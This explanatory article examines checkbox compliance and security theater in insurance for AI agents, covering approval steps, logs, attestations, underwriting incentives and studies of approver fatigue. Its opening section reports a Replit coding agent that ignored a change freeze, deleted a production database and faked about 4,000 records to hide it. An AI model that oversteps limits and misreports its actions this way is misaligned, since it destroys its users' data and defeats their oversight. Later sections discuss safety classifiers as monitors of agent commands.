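# Checkbox compliance and security theater in AI agent insurance

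## What an insurer asks for and what a control must do

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, such as running commands, moving money or issuing refunds, rather than only producing text. Insurers have begun to sell policies against the harm that agents cause, and many ask the buyer for controls, which are measures to prevent, detect or limit harm. They usually ask for an approval step, where the agent waits for a person to allow an action, a log of what the agent did, and an attestation, which is a signed statement that a control is in place. All of these can exist on paper without stopping any harm, a failure commonly called checkbox compliance or security theater. Insurers have a direct interest in spotting it because they pay for most of the harm that a control fails to stop.

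*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to insure agents, cites a coding agent from the software company Replit. Its users had told it to freeze all changes, which was a control of a sort. The agent deleted a production database anyway and faked about 4,000 records to cover up the deletion.

### An invented retailer

A hypothetical retailer has a customer-service agent that takes 20,000 actions a day, such as looking up orders, changing addresses and issuing refunds. Each day the agent sends the 200 actions that the retailer considers risky to an employee for approval, which makes 50,000 requests over a year of 250 working days. One request in 10,000 is dangerous (say, a bulk refund to accounts that a fraudster controls) and would cost $200,000 if it went through. The employee therefore receives five dangerous requests in an average year, which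 would cause $1 million in losses if nobody stopped them. These figures exclude any harm from the 19,800 daily actions that nobody reviews beforehand.

The catch rate, *c*, is the share of dangerous requests that the approver stops. Expected annual losses are $1 million × (1 − *c*). With the same written procedure, the retailer would expect to lose $100,000 a year at a catch rate of 0.9 and $1 million a year at a catch rate of zero.

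### From application to claim

An insurance policy is a contract in which the insured, here the retailer, pays a premium and the insurer pays for certain losses up to a limit. An exclusion removes a particular kind of loss from the cover. The insured usually bears part of each loss, most often through a deductible, a fixed sum that it pays before the insurer pays anything. This gives the insured some reason to be careful. Insurers call the weakening of that reason moral hazard. The retailer bears a sixth of each loss, about $33,000, and the insurer bears the other $167,000 or so. In a year without a working control, the retailer loses roughly $167,000 and the insurer $833,000.

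The retailer first fills out a written application, often with a broker's help, and at this stage the insurer sees only what the retailer chooses to write. Philadelphia Indemnity, a US insurer, asks applicants what percentage of their revenue comes from AI software or services, according to Law360's *Best Practices For AI Disclosures In Insurance Applications*. In its *Spotlight* on AI, the broker Lockton lists more detailed questions that some insurers have begun to ask, including which AI tools the company has approved, who may use them and for what, and how it trains its staff. Lockton adds that many insurers seem satisfied for now with what companies submit about AI.

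The underwriter, who decides for the insurer whether to cover the risk, at what price and on what terms, can ask for more. IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* describes insurers starting to look for a human in the loop when AI helps write to clients, and for logging and auditing of what the AI produces. Trout and colleagues would have underwriters go further and ask whether the agent recommends actions or executes them, what access it has, what its incident logs contain, and how human oversight works, ideally including how often people override the agent. They also want tests of the agent itself, including deliberate attempts to break it. Ordinary practice lags well behind this proposal. A mid-2025 Lloyd's Market Association survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's insurance market, quoted in CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to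 Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), found that insurers collected little data on AI use during underwriting.

The underwriter then uses this file to set a premium, starting with expected loss, which is how often harm happens multiplied by what it costs. Trout and colleagues adjust that figure for the amount of use, the specifications of the system, the sector, and the chance that one failure hits many policyholders at once, and then add a profit margin. For the retailer, the insurer's share of expected loss is about $833,000 if the approval step does nothing and about $83,000 if it catches nine dangerous requests in ten. These figures differ by a factor of ten, and the underwriter can't tell from a description of the approval step which one to use.

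Most policies come up for renewal after a year. At renewal, insurers want strong audit trails and a person who can override the model's decision, according to Risk & Insurance's *AI Risk Is Here*. Between renewals, the underwriter may see nothing. Trout and colleagues suggest filling this gap with telemetry, data that a running system automatically sends out about its settings and activity. Insurers could get it from cloud companies and the providers of the underlying AI models. Telemetry could show whether the agent stops at its approval steps as designed, but a record of the stop does not, on its own, show that the person at that step read the request.

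An insurer usually looks most closely at the insured after a loss, when its claims adjuster investigates what happened and whether the policy covers it. Trout and colleagues write that good records let the adjuster compare what the insured did with what it said it would do. Without those records, the adjuster has little beyond the insured's own account. If the comparison reveals a material false statement in the application, the insurer may seek rescission, which cancels the policy from its start. The insurer may therefore get the evidence that would have determined the policy's price in January only in October, after $200,000 has been lost.

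### Cover for AI agents in late 2026

Until recently, a firm like the retailer would have relied on its ordinary policies: general liability for injury and damage to others, professional liability for mistakes in its services, and cyber insurance for attacks and outages. Few of these policies mentioned AI, either to cover it or to exclude it, which insurers call silent coverage. Trout and colleagues estimate that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent as of March 2026. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures agents, and Rosanes reports in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that some in the industry think AIUC's warnings are overstated for that reason. This conflict of interest is more a reason to doubt the size of the figure than the existence of silent coverage, which CSIS and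 Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, also describe.

Insurance policies are starting to address AI explicitly, and much of the new wording excludes it. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts the standard forms behind most US general liability policies, introduced optional wording on generative AI. One form, CG 40 47, excludes injury and damage "arising out of" any trained system that can create content, including code. Lyons calls the definition broad, and it includes agents, since developers currently build them on models of this kind. CSIS found that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators have approved over 80 percent of insurers' requests for them. The insurer W. R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim that involves even an "alleged use" of AI. In July ISO confirmed that it was drafting exclusions specifically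 for agents.

An approved filing permits an insurer to use an exclusion but does not add it to any policy. AIG has secured the option and says it has no current plans to use it. Lockton still describes AI-specific exclusions as the exception, but Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, reports that they are spreading through general and professional liability policies and that most clients have not checked their cover. Both accounts could be right if exclusions are still uncommon but spreading quickly, though the filings do not show how many policies in force contain one.

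Cyber insurers, by contrast, are mostly clarifying how existing wording applies to AI rather than adding exclusions, as Claims Journal reported in *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). That leaves some cases where coverage is unclear. A company might give an agent access to its network to fix security flaws, and the agent might exploit one of them and expose customer data. The loss would involve no hacker and perhaps no unauthorised access, but most cyber policies require a security event of that sort before they pay. Lockton Re (2026) works through a claim with no breach or malice, in which a customer-service chatbot promises customers warranty terms that do not exist.

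Some insurers sell dedicated policies for such losses. Since 2018, Munich Re has sold one that pays when a model's performance falls below an agreed level. The insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines in June 2026. According to CSIS, Armilla offers limits of up to $25 million and AIUC up to $50 million. *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) reports that AIUC sells its cover alongside a safety standard, AIUC-1, and independent audits, with a price meant to reflect how safe the agent is. A start-up called Harbor raised $10 million in October 2026 to monitor all of a company's agents, block bad actions before they happen and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Erin Kenneally, whose own firm aims to supply underwriters with evidence on AI risk, says most companies have not bought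 an AI-specific policy (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*).

### Three questions about any control

CSIS attributes much of the insurers' retreat to a lack of information, and complains in particular that insurers cannot tell whether policyholders have the controls they claim. Confirming that a control exists is the easiest part. An underwriter also needs to know whether its design would stop the harm and whether it works in daily use, which auditors call operating effectiveness.

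Accountants have for years assessed the design of controls separately from their operation. In a SOC 2 report, an accountant examines how a service company protects the systems and data it handles for others. The accountant gives an opinion on whether the company describes its system fairly, whether its controls are suitably designed and, only in some engagements, whether they operate effectively, according to the Journal of Accountancy. A type 1 report covers only description and design, while a type 2 report also covers operating effectiveness, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Appraising Operating Effectiveness of Controls for Your SOC 1 or 2 Audit*. A company can therefore hold a clean type 1 report on an approval step that no auditor has tested in use.

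Suppose the retailer's agent must get an employee's approval before issuing any refund above $500. The control exists in the software, but its design is poor because the agent, or a fraudster steering it, can split $200,000 into several hundred refunds just under the threshold. Those refunds never reach the approver, so refusing every bad request would not prevent the loss. Now suppose the retailer fixes this by adding up refunds per account and per day. The design is then sound, but the underwriter still does not know the catch rate, which depends on how carefully a tired employee reviews the 140th request of the afternoon.

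Trout and colleagues point out that asking whether a car has brakes is different from measuring its braking distance. A document can often show that a control exists, but judging its design takes someone who understands the agent. Finding out whether the control operates effectively takes observation or a test, and the answer goes out of date.

| Requested item | Does it exist? | Would the design stop the harm? | Does it work in daily use? |
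|---|---|---|---|
| Approval step | The software makes the agent wait | Every dangerous action reaches a person, with enough detail to judge it | Approvers refuse the dangerous requests |
| Activity log | The system writes entries | A harmful action leaves an entry that a reader could recognise in time to act | Somebody notices and responds |
| Attestation | An officer of the company has signed it | The wording is precise enough to be true or false | The running system matches the wording today |

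An attestation belongs in this table, although it prevents nothing itself. Its value depends on how accurately it describes other controls to the underwriter.

### Checkbox compliance, security theater and the three gaps

Checkbox compliance means producing the documents a requirement calls for without achieving its purpose. It depends on a regulator, customer, insurer or other party that sets the requirement and accepts the documents as proof.

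Security theater is an older and broader idea. According to Popik's *Security Theater*, the security expert Bruce Schneier introduced the term in his 2003 book *Beyond Fear*. In *Beyond Security Theater*, Schneier (2009) applies it to measures that "make people feel more secure without doing anything to actually improve their security". One example is the office lobby guard who checks every visitor's photo ID, although nobody has explained what danger this averts. Another is the National Guard troops who carried unloaded guns in US airports after the attacks of September 2001. In ordinary use, the term also covers measures that add a little safety and a lot of the appearance of safety. This looser sense is the useful one for insurance, because few controls have no effect at all.

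Schneier attributes security theater to public fear and politicians' need to be seen acting. He grants that the feeling of security matters in its own right, since terrorism works through fear. That defence does not apply to insurers, because feeling reassured by an approval step does not change the claims an underwriter pays.

Checkbox compliance and security theater overlap but are not the same. A ticked box for "human oversight" that only an underwriter sees is checkbox compliance but hardly theater. An approval screen that a retailer shows to its customers and its insurer, and that its staff click through all day, is both. Neither term implies bad faith, since the employee at the screen may sincerely believe that the approvals provide oversight.

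With AI agents, the failure tends to take one of three forms. The most familiar is reflexive approval. The retailer's approver handles 200 requests in an eight-hour day, about one every two and a half minutes, and 9,999 in 10,000 should be approved. An approver who accepts every request without reading it is right 99.99 percent of the time but has a catch rate of zero. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that comes from approving many routine requests.

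Another gap is logs that go unread. The retailer's agent logs 20,000 entries a day, and they don't help detect trouble unless a person or a program checks them. An adjuster can still use the log after a loss to reconstruct what the agent did, so an insurer may have good reason to require a log that does nothing to reduce losses. The insurer may then credit the log as if it did reduce them.

The remaining gap is between the signed statement and the running system. Trout and colleagues note that policyholders often answer questionnaires incorrectly, sometimes through misunderstanding and sometimes on purpose. An answer can also be true when it is given and become false later. Suppose the retailer attests in January that a person approves every refund above $500, and in March an engineer raises the threshold to $5,000 to clear a backlog without telling anyone outside the team. This gap can hurt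 the insured as well as the insurer. If the answer was already false in January and the insurer succeeds in rescinding the policy, the retailer bears all $200,000 of the next loss instead of a sixth of it.

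## Spotting requirements that reward paperwork

An insurer that pays five-sixths of every loss has good reason to want controls that work. Cyber insurers have had the same reason for about two decades, and they still rely mainly on questionnaires. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, expect AI insurance to repeat this history. They recall that in October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand cyber insurance. Officials hoped that insurers would learn from claims which precautions worked and give discounts to companies that took them. The market grew, but those discounts mostly did not appear.

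### Why insurers accept documents

A questionnaire costs an insurer almost nothing, while an expert inspection of a small customer can cost more than the losses it might prevent. *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (2019) models when an insurer should check the security claims behind a discount. For information firms, it uses a median data-breach loss of $170,000 and a frequency of about 0.015 breaches a year, which multiply to about $2,550 a year. (The true average is probably higher, since a few enormous breaches pull the mean above the median.) If we assume an inspection costs $10,000, inspecting every applicant would use up about four years of expected losses. Inspecting only the customers who make a claim would cost an average of $150 per policy per year.

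That arithmetic helps explain why insurers check most carefully after a loss. It doesn't apply to the retailer, whose insurer expects to pay about $833,000 a year if the approval step does nothing. A $10,000 inspection is cheap by comparison, and an underwriter who skips it is following a habit from policies where inspections cost more than they saved.

Questionnaires also miss important details. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that a company may encrypt its data badly, or use multi-factor authentication (MFA), which asks for a second proof of identity besides a password, but forget to enable it on some old accounts. It can truthfully tick "yes" in both cases. Renewal checks may be even less thorough. An underwriter quoted in *The Data that Drives Cyber Insurance* (2020) described checking only whether the client had changed its business or made a claim in the past 12 months.

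To ask better questions, insurers would need to know which answers go with fewer losses, and they have poor data on this. Companies did not have to report most cyber incidents, and attackers changed their methods as defences improved. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) report that a surge of ransomware (attacks that lock up a company's data until it pays) surprised insurers in 2019 and 2020, and many policyholders' premiums doubled or tripled. They expect AI losses to be at least as hard to predict. Many AI failures are accidents, which should be easier to predict than attacks, but the technology changes so fast that old records may not help much.

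Even honest and complete claims data would take a long time to expose a useless control at a single company. Suppose a firm faces one dangerous request every five years, rather than the retailer's five a year. It would have about an 82 percent chance of a year without a loss if its approval step caught nothing, and about a 98 percent chance if the step caught 90 percent of such requests. A year without a loss is likely either way, so the underwriter learns little from it.

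Competition also pushes insurers toward paperwork. Schwarcz and Wolff write that brokers and clients press insurers to keep assessments light, and that many cyber insurers stick with questionnaires to avoid upsetting customers. An insurer that requires a week of testing may lose business to a rival that requires only a signature. This pressure should ease when cover is scarce. As more ordinary policies exclude AI, insurers that sell dedicated AI cover may be better able to insist on tests.

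Most cyber insurers set prices by a customer's revenue and industry sector because they can't assess security well, according to Schwarcz and Wolff. This pricing can be accurate enough across thousands of policies to keep an insurer solvent, but it doesn't lower a customer's premium for better security. The retailer would pay the same whether its approver caught nine in ten dangerous requests or none.

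### Records as a legal defence

A liability policy pays when somebody sues the insured. A written procedure, a training record or a file of signed approvals can help show that the company took reasonable care, even if the safeguards it documents never prevented any harm. Such paperwork can therefore reduce what the insurer pays without making anyone safer. Schwarcz and Wolff worry that AI insurers will require "symbolic safeguards" for this reason. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, otherwise defends insurers against Schwarcz and Wolff's criticism but concedes that spending on lawyers is sometimes a safer investment for a liability insurer than spending on safety.

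The value of a paper defence depends on who suffers the loss. If the retailer's agent refunds $200,000 to a fraudster, the retailer loses its own money, and a training record won't recover it. The same record may reduce the settlement if the agent exposes customers' addresses and they sue.

Legal risk also discourages companies from writing down how well their controls work. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) is based on 69 interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and others between 2020 and 2022. US law lets a client withhold certain communications with its lawyers, and material prepared for litigation, from an opponent. After a breach, lawyers often help hire the investigators and control what they write, hoping this protection will cover the findings. A 2020 ruling involving the bank Capital One made many lawyers doubt that it would.

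About half of the 23 lawyers interviewed told investigators as standard practice not to write a final report, and none always encouraged one. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in under 5 percent of cases. Insurers almost never received written findings. They usually got a phone call, and several complained that the information was inaccurate or too vague to improve their underwriting. Some hesitated to demand more for fear of losing business. Insurers also had a financial reason to go along with the lawyers, since a cyber insurer often pays for the lawsuit too. One underwriter, whose firm rebuilt its ransomware model after heavy losses in 2020, admitted to relying on personal understanding rather than real data.

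Interviews like these can't show how common each practice is. They do suggest that the existing reports are biased, because lawyers were more willing to commission a report when the victim had strong security. An insurer that studied only those reports would see many breaches at well-defended companies and might underrate the defences.

Some lawyers also edited assessments made before any breach. One described telling an assessor to leave a terrible report in draft. Most interviewees thought the benefits of such assessments outweighed the legal risk, but the retailer's lawyers might still object to measuring a catch rate, because a finding that its approver misses most dangerous requests would give evidence to anyone who later sues. Without that measurement, the retailer can show only a reassuring procedure. An underwriter who asks for test results should therefore also ask whether the company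 ran other tests or received earlier drafts.

### Measurable effort and symbolic compliance

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained part of this pattern in a 1991 paper on workers with several tasks, some easy to measure and others barely measurable. If a school pays teachers for test scores, they have a reason to spend more time on test practice and less on curiosity or careful reasoning, which the tests measure poorly. A stronger reward for the measurable task draws more effort away from the others. Holmström and Milgrom showed that a fixed wage with no bonus can be the better contract.

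The retailer also has two tasks, producing documents about its approval step and keeping its approver alert. The insurer can easily observe only the first. A discount for documents encourages more of them and may draw staff and money away from keeping the approver alert. If the insurer can't measure alertness, it may do better to give no discount for the approval step. The argument is weaker when doing one task helps with the other. For example, a company writing a procedure may discover that nobody handles approvals at weekends.

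Checkbox compliance can also arise without anyone planning it. In a 1977 paper, the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt formal structures partly because outsiders regard them as proper. Following those structures strictly would often get in the way of the work, so organisations keep the structures and the work only loosely connected. For example, the compliance office maintains the approval procedure while the operations team clears the queue, and neither looks closely at what the other does.

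Lauren Edelman found a similar process in American employment law. Civil-rights statutes banned discrimination without specifying what employers had to do to comply. Employers responded with written policies, grievance procedures and equal-opportunity offices, and judges increasingly accepted these as evidence of compliance, often without examining whether they worked. Shauhin Talesh extended this research to cyber insurance and described insurers as "compliance managers" that provide customers with advice, training and legal services as well as coverage.

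"Human oversight" of AI agents is vague in much the same way. If enough insurers accept an approval screen as proof of oversight, companies may come to think that having the screen is all oversight means. Changing the discount wouldn't fully solve this, because the retailer's customers and regulators may accept the screen too. The underwriter can at least check whether practice differs from the written procedure by talking to the employee who handles the requests as well as the compliance office that wrote it.

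### The retailer's choice

The retailer can choose between two approval steps. The paper version costs $20,000 a year and catches 13.6 percent of dangerous requests (the next section gives the basis for that figure). The working version costs $300,000 and catches 90 percent. The retailer still expects $1 million a year in losses without any control and bears a sixth of them. Its annual gain from a control is

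discount + ($1 million × catch rate ÷ 6) − cost.

| | Paper version | Working version |
|---|---|---|
| Annual cost | $20,000 | $300,000 |
| Reduction in the retailer's own losses | $23,000 | $150,000 |
| Gain if either version earns a $200,000 discount | $203,000 | $50,000 |
| Gain if only tested performance earns the discount | $3,000 | $50,000 |
| Gain with no discount | $3,000 | −$150,000 |

When either version earns the discount, the retailer is about $153,000 a year better off with the paper version. For the retailer and insurer combined, the working version costs $300,000 and prevents $900,000 of harm, a net saving of $600,000, while the paper version saves a net $116,000. The retailer's sensible choice therefore leaves the two companies together $484,000 a year worse off.

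A larger discount wouldn't change the retailer's choice if both versions earned it. At $400,000 for either, the paper version would still leave the retailer $153,000 better off. The retailer would choose the working version only if it earned a discount at least $153,000 larger, and the insurer can't offer that unless it can tell the two apart. The section on price covers how large a discount the insurer can afford.

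The insurer could also make the retailer bear more of each loss. If the retailer's share were about 37 percent instead of a sixth, it would do as well with the working version as with the paper version, even without a discount or test. The insurer would not have to measure anything, but the retailer bought insurance to avoid losses of that size.

The result depends on these invented costs, so an underwriter should try others. If the working version cost less than about $147,000, the retailer would choose it even if the paper version earned the same discount. The working version also prevents nearly four more incidents a year than the paper version, so an extra $40,000 per incident in lost customers, which the policy doesn't cover, would be enough to make the retailer choose it. The retailer might also fear that its insurer will refuse a claim because a control fell short of what the retailer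 had promised, as in the disputes involving the insurer Travelers and the city of Hamilton in Canada.

### The case that insurers do reduce losses

Schwarcz and Wolff's critics reply that insurers have strong reasons to care about real safety. Once an insurer has sold a policy, every loss it prevents adds to its profit. Trout cites fire insurers that encouraged brick construction and car insurers that paid for crash ratings. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) accepts that insurance creates moral hazard and asks when insurers' efforts more than make up for it. The answer depends partly on who buys the cover, the kind of risk and how the market works. Trout now works for AIUC but did this research before joining and without its funding.

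Trout's reply on pricing is only partly convincing. When premiums depend on a company's size and the scale of its AI use, the company pays more as it uses more AI, so even crude pricing discourages some risk-taking. But this pricing gives the retailer no reason to improve the approval step for the 200 requests it already sends each day. Trout's point about data is stronger. A nuclear insurer had to wait for accidents, but anyone with access to an AI system can attack it on purpose and count the failures. An underwriter can test a human approver in much the same way, without waiting years for claims.

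Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, likewise expect premiums tied to safety standards and certification to encourage responsible development. That effect depends on how closely certification tracks actual safety. If a company can get certified with documents alone, the premium rewards choosing paperwork, as it did for the retailer.

Multi-factor authentication (MFA) is the usual example of insurers' influence. *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* (Riedenstein, 2025) credits cyber insurers' worries with making it standard. *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (Risk & Insurance, 2025) reports that 90 to 100 percent of companies in a large survey had adopted it by 2025. Insurers probably deserve some credit, since many refused cover without it. But ransomware also gave companies their own reason to adopt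 it, and nobody has cleanly separated the two effects.

Adoption of multi-factor authentication (MFA) is a poor measure of its quality. In early 2026 an advisory board at the cyber-risk company NetDiligence warned that weak MFA gives a false sense of security, because attackers routinely get around codes sent by text message or email and exploit old login methods that companies leave switched on.

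The best evidence that answers on a form can predict claims comes from *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, a 2023 paper by the insurance broker Marsh McLennan. It matched companies' answers to a long security questionnaire with US claims, and with reports of incidents that caused no insured loss, from November 2020 to November 2021. For each control, it divided the incident rate among companies that answered "no" by the rate among those that answered "yes". A ratio of 2 means companies without the control had incidents twice as often.

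The highest ratio, 5.58, was for software that automatically enforces secure settings across a company's computers. Tight management of administrator rights on individual machines scored 2.92, and a target of fixing high-severity flaws within a week scored 2.19. Questionnaire answers can evidently be informative. But the companies reported on themselves, and the study looked at each control separately, so a company that enforces secure settings may have fewer incidents because it does many other things well. The study also doesn't state how many companies took part or give margins of error.

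The top result has another weakness for underwriting, because 96 percent of companies answered "yes". If that share and the study's overall incident rate of 9.6 percent describe the same companies, about 45 percent of those that answered "no" had an incident, compared with about 8 percent of those that answered "yes". An underwriter could use the question to find a small group of very bad risks, but roughly four in five incidents would still have happened at companies that answered "yes", and the answer can't help an underwriter choose among those companies.

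The results for MFA varied with the wording of the question. Requiring it for remote logins scored 1.25, but requiring it for administrator accounts scored 0.85 and for the most sensitive systems 0.84, so companies with those last two measures had slightly more incidents than companies without them. Companies that answered "yes" to all three questions did better, with a ratio of 1.44. An insurer that asked only about administrator accounts would have given credit for an answer with no visible benefit.

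Marsh's follow-up study, *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025), looked more closely at how companies used their controls. Each additional 25 percent of laptops and workstations covered by endpoint detection and response (EDR), software that watches machines for signs of attack, was associated with a further 10 percent drop in the likelihood of a breach. Phishing-resistant MFA was associated with a 9 percent lower likelihood than other MFA. Companies that regularly rehearsed their response to a breach were 13 percent less likely to have a serious incident. Part of the reason may be that a rehearsal is hard to fake with a document, but careful companies are also more likely to hold rehearsals. On training, Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) reports that up-to-date content and realistic phishing simulations mattered more than the number of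 sessions, so an insurer that counts sessions is measuring the less important factor.

The share of companies with a target window for fixing critical flaws rose from 53 to 89 percent in the two years between the studies, according to Risk & Insurance. That increase deserves suspicion because a company can quickly set a target without fixing flaws any faster. It may reflect better security, better form-filling or some of each, and a question about targets can't distinguish between them.

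Insurers can also collect facts that don't depend on the customer's word. Some now scan customers' systems continuously for weaknesses, Trout reports. At-Bay's *Performance of email security slips as email-related cyber incidents increase 30%* compares the cyber insurer's 2024 claims by the equipment customers used for remote access. Businesses that ran their own VPN, a gateway for remote workers, were nearly four times as likely to suffer ransomware as businesses with other arrangements. That comparison may exaggerate the danger of the equipment itself, since companies that run their own VPN may differ in other ways. At-Bay's later *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026) draws on more than 100,000 policy years. Attackers got in through remote access in 87 percent of At-Bay's ransomware claims in 2025, up from 80 percent the year before, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware, fraud, and lawsuits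 drive cyber insurance claims to new peaks*. At-Bay can often see remote-access equipment from outside, so a customer can't improve its answer by rewording it.

Wolff has since described the record more mildly, writing in Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) that cyber insurers began to give better security advice as incidents and data accumulated. She still considers AI loss data a weak basis for predicting the most important risks. The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Insurers can learn which controls work, but cyber insurers needed many years and many claims to do so. Underwriters of AI agents have few claims so far, so they have to judge the requirements themselves.

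### How to sort requirements

An underwriter can do much of this before meeting any applicant, because the weakness often lies in the wording of the requirement.

1. **Name the loss.** Write down which loss the requirement should prevent or shrink, and how. If it helps only after the loss, as a stored log does, keep it for handling claims and give no discount for it.
2. **Find the cheapest way to comply.** Ask what a hurried but honest company could do to make the answer true. For "a person approves every risky action", it could assign one employee to click through 200 requests a day.
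3. **Compare the benefits.** Estimate how much loss the cheapest version prevents as a share of what a working version prevents. For the retailer's approval step, the share is 13.6 ÷ 90, or about 15 percent. A rough guess is usually enough, since the aim is to separate "nearly all" from "hardly any".
4. **Imagine the control has failed.** Ask whether the evidence would look any different. An attentive approver and a careless one both approve almost everything on an ordinary day, so their records look nearly identical.
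5. **Decide what earns the discount.** If the cheapest version does most of the work, proof that the control exists is enough. Otherwise, reword the requirement or make the discount depend on a test. If neither is practical, leave the control out of the price.

Applied to the retailer, the procedure gives results like these. Apart from the 15 percent, the shares are rough judgements.

| Requirement | Cheapest way to comply | Share of the benefit | What earns a discount |
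|---|---|---|---|
| The payment company sends refunds only to the card that paid, up to the purchase price | Switch the rule on | Nearly all, for refund fraud | Confirmation from the payment company |
| A person approves risky actions | An employee clicks through them | About 15 percent | A tested catch rate |
| A named person responds to log alerts within an hour | Put a name on a rota | Hardly any if nobody responds | A timed response to a trial alert |
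| The company keeps logs for a year | Pay for storage | Hardly any | Nothing, but keep the requirement for claims |
| The company has a written AI policy | Copy a template | Hardly any | Nothing on its own |

The refund rule is a good requirement because it doesn't depend on anyone's attention. Even if a tired employee approves the fraudster's request, the payment company will refuse to send the money to a new account. The rule doesn't prevent wrong address changes or leaks of customer data, so the underwriter should credit it only against refund losses. Somebody could also switch it off after the policy starts, so the confirmation needs renewing.

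The underwriter should sort the list again before each renewal, starting with the questions that nearly every applicant now answers "yes". Those questions can stay as minimum conditions for cover, but any discount should move to a harder question, such as how many machines the software covers or how many dangerous requests the approver stopped.

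## Recognising an approval step that has become a formality

The 13.6 percent catch rate for the paper version of the retailer's approval step comes from an experiment that the AI company Anthropic ran on Claude Code, its coding agent, and published in August 2026. Claude Code had normally asked a person for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic wanted to replace most of these requests with an automated check, so it measured how well people had been reviewing them.

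### An experiment with 1,053 testers

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

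The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times out of 1,053, or 13.6 percent. Anthropic gave the same commands to its classifier, an AI model that blocks actions it classifies as destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's systems. The classifier blocked 937, or 89 percent. Testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

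The retailer's approver gets one request every two and a half minutes and reaches the 50th after about two hours. If the approver caught 17 percent of dangerous requests up to then and 5 percent for the rest of the day, the daily average would be 8 percent. The retailer's expected loss would be $920,000 a year, only $80,000 less than with no approval step at all.

The sample is large enough to put the testers' true rate between about 11.5 and 15.7 percent, so the main doubt about these results is whether the testers behaved like people at work. They used a test environment where the command threatened none of their own code, and a developer whose own database is at risk may look harder. But the testers were probably more careful because they knew someone was watching. They also met one dangerous command in a single session, while the retailer's approver meets one about every 50 working days.

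Each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so the result is consistent both with everyone catching one command in seven and with one person in seven catching nearly all of them. This matters to an underwriter because the retailer has a single approver, whose catch rate could be far from the average. Anthropic also doesn't report whether the position of the dangerous prompt was randomised. If it wasn't, some of the fall from 17 to 5 percent may reflect the habits of testers who click fast enough to get through 50 prompts.

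Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it reported the results in the announcement that made the classifier the default for most individual and team customers. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Willison (2026) finds it entirely believable that constant confirmation fails, but points out that the classifier still let 11 percent of the commands through. He wants more independent verification of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads.

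Anthropic also looked at real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the classifier. This agrees with the experiment but is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode, the sample covered only flagged sessions from customers who share their data, and another AI model graded the harm.

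### Why approvers stop looking

Habituation means responding less to something that keeps recurring. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues explain that the brain compares each new warning with its memory of earlier ones and pays less attention when they match. In their field experiment, 102 people installed apps on their own phones over three weeks and saw a permission warning each time. About a third of the warnings listed a permission most people would consider risky. People who always saw the same design rejected 87 percent of the risky apps at first and 55 percent by the end. When the design kept changing, rejections fell only to 76 percent.

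These people saw fewer than five warnings per working day, compared with the retailer's 200. A day without warnings restored some of their attention, but not enough to stop the decline. Vance and colleagues acknowledge that people may instead have learned that the warnings were false alarms, because nothing bad ever happened to those who installed a risky app. The researchers doubt that this explains everything, because the group with changing designs also came to no harm but stayed more careful.

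False alarms do seem to matter in hospitals, where prescribing software warns doctors about drug interactions and allergies. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), a research review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues, found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 percent of these alerts. Many of the overrides were correct because the alerts were irrelevant to the patient. The retailer's approver also learns to expect false alarms, because almost all the requests are harmless.

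People also miss rare dangers because they want more evidence before reporting one. Psychologists who study visual search, such as looking for a weapon in an X-ray of a bag, call this threshold the criterion. They distinguish it from sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell a target from a harmless item. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets became rare, the criterion shifted by about 1.8 standard deviations towards reporting nothing, while sensitivity showed no reliable change. Smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts, so the true average may be lower.

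*A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes an experiment in which people detected about 93 percent of targets when half of the images contained one, but about 70 percent when only 1 percent did. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates for rare targets as high as 30 percent among radiologists and 95 percent among baggage screeners. If approvers behave the same way, training the retailer's employee to recognise fraud may help less than expected, because the employee may already know what fraud looks like and still need too much evidence before refusing.

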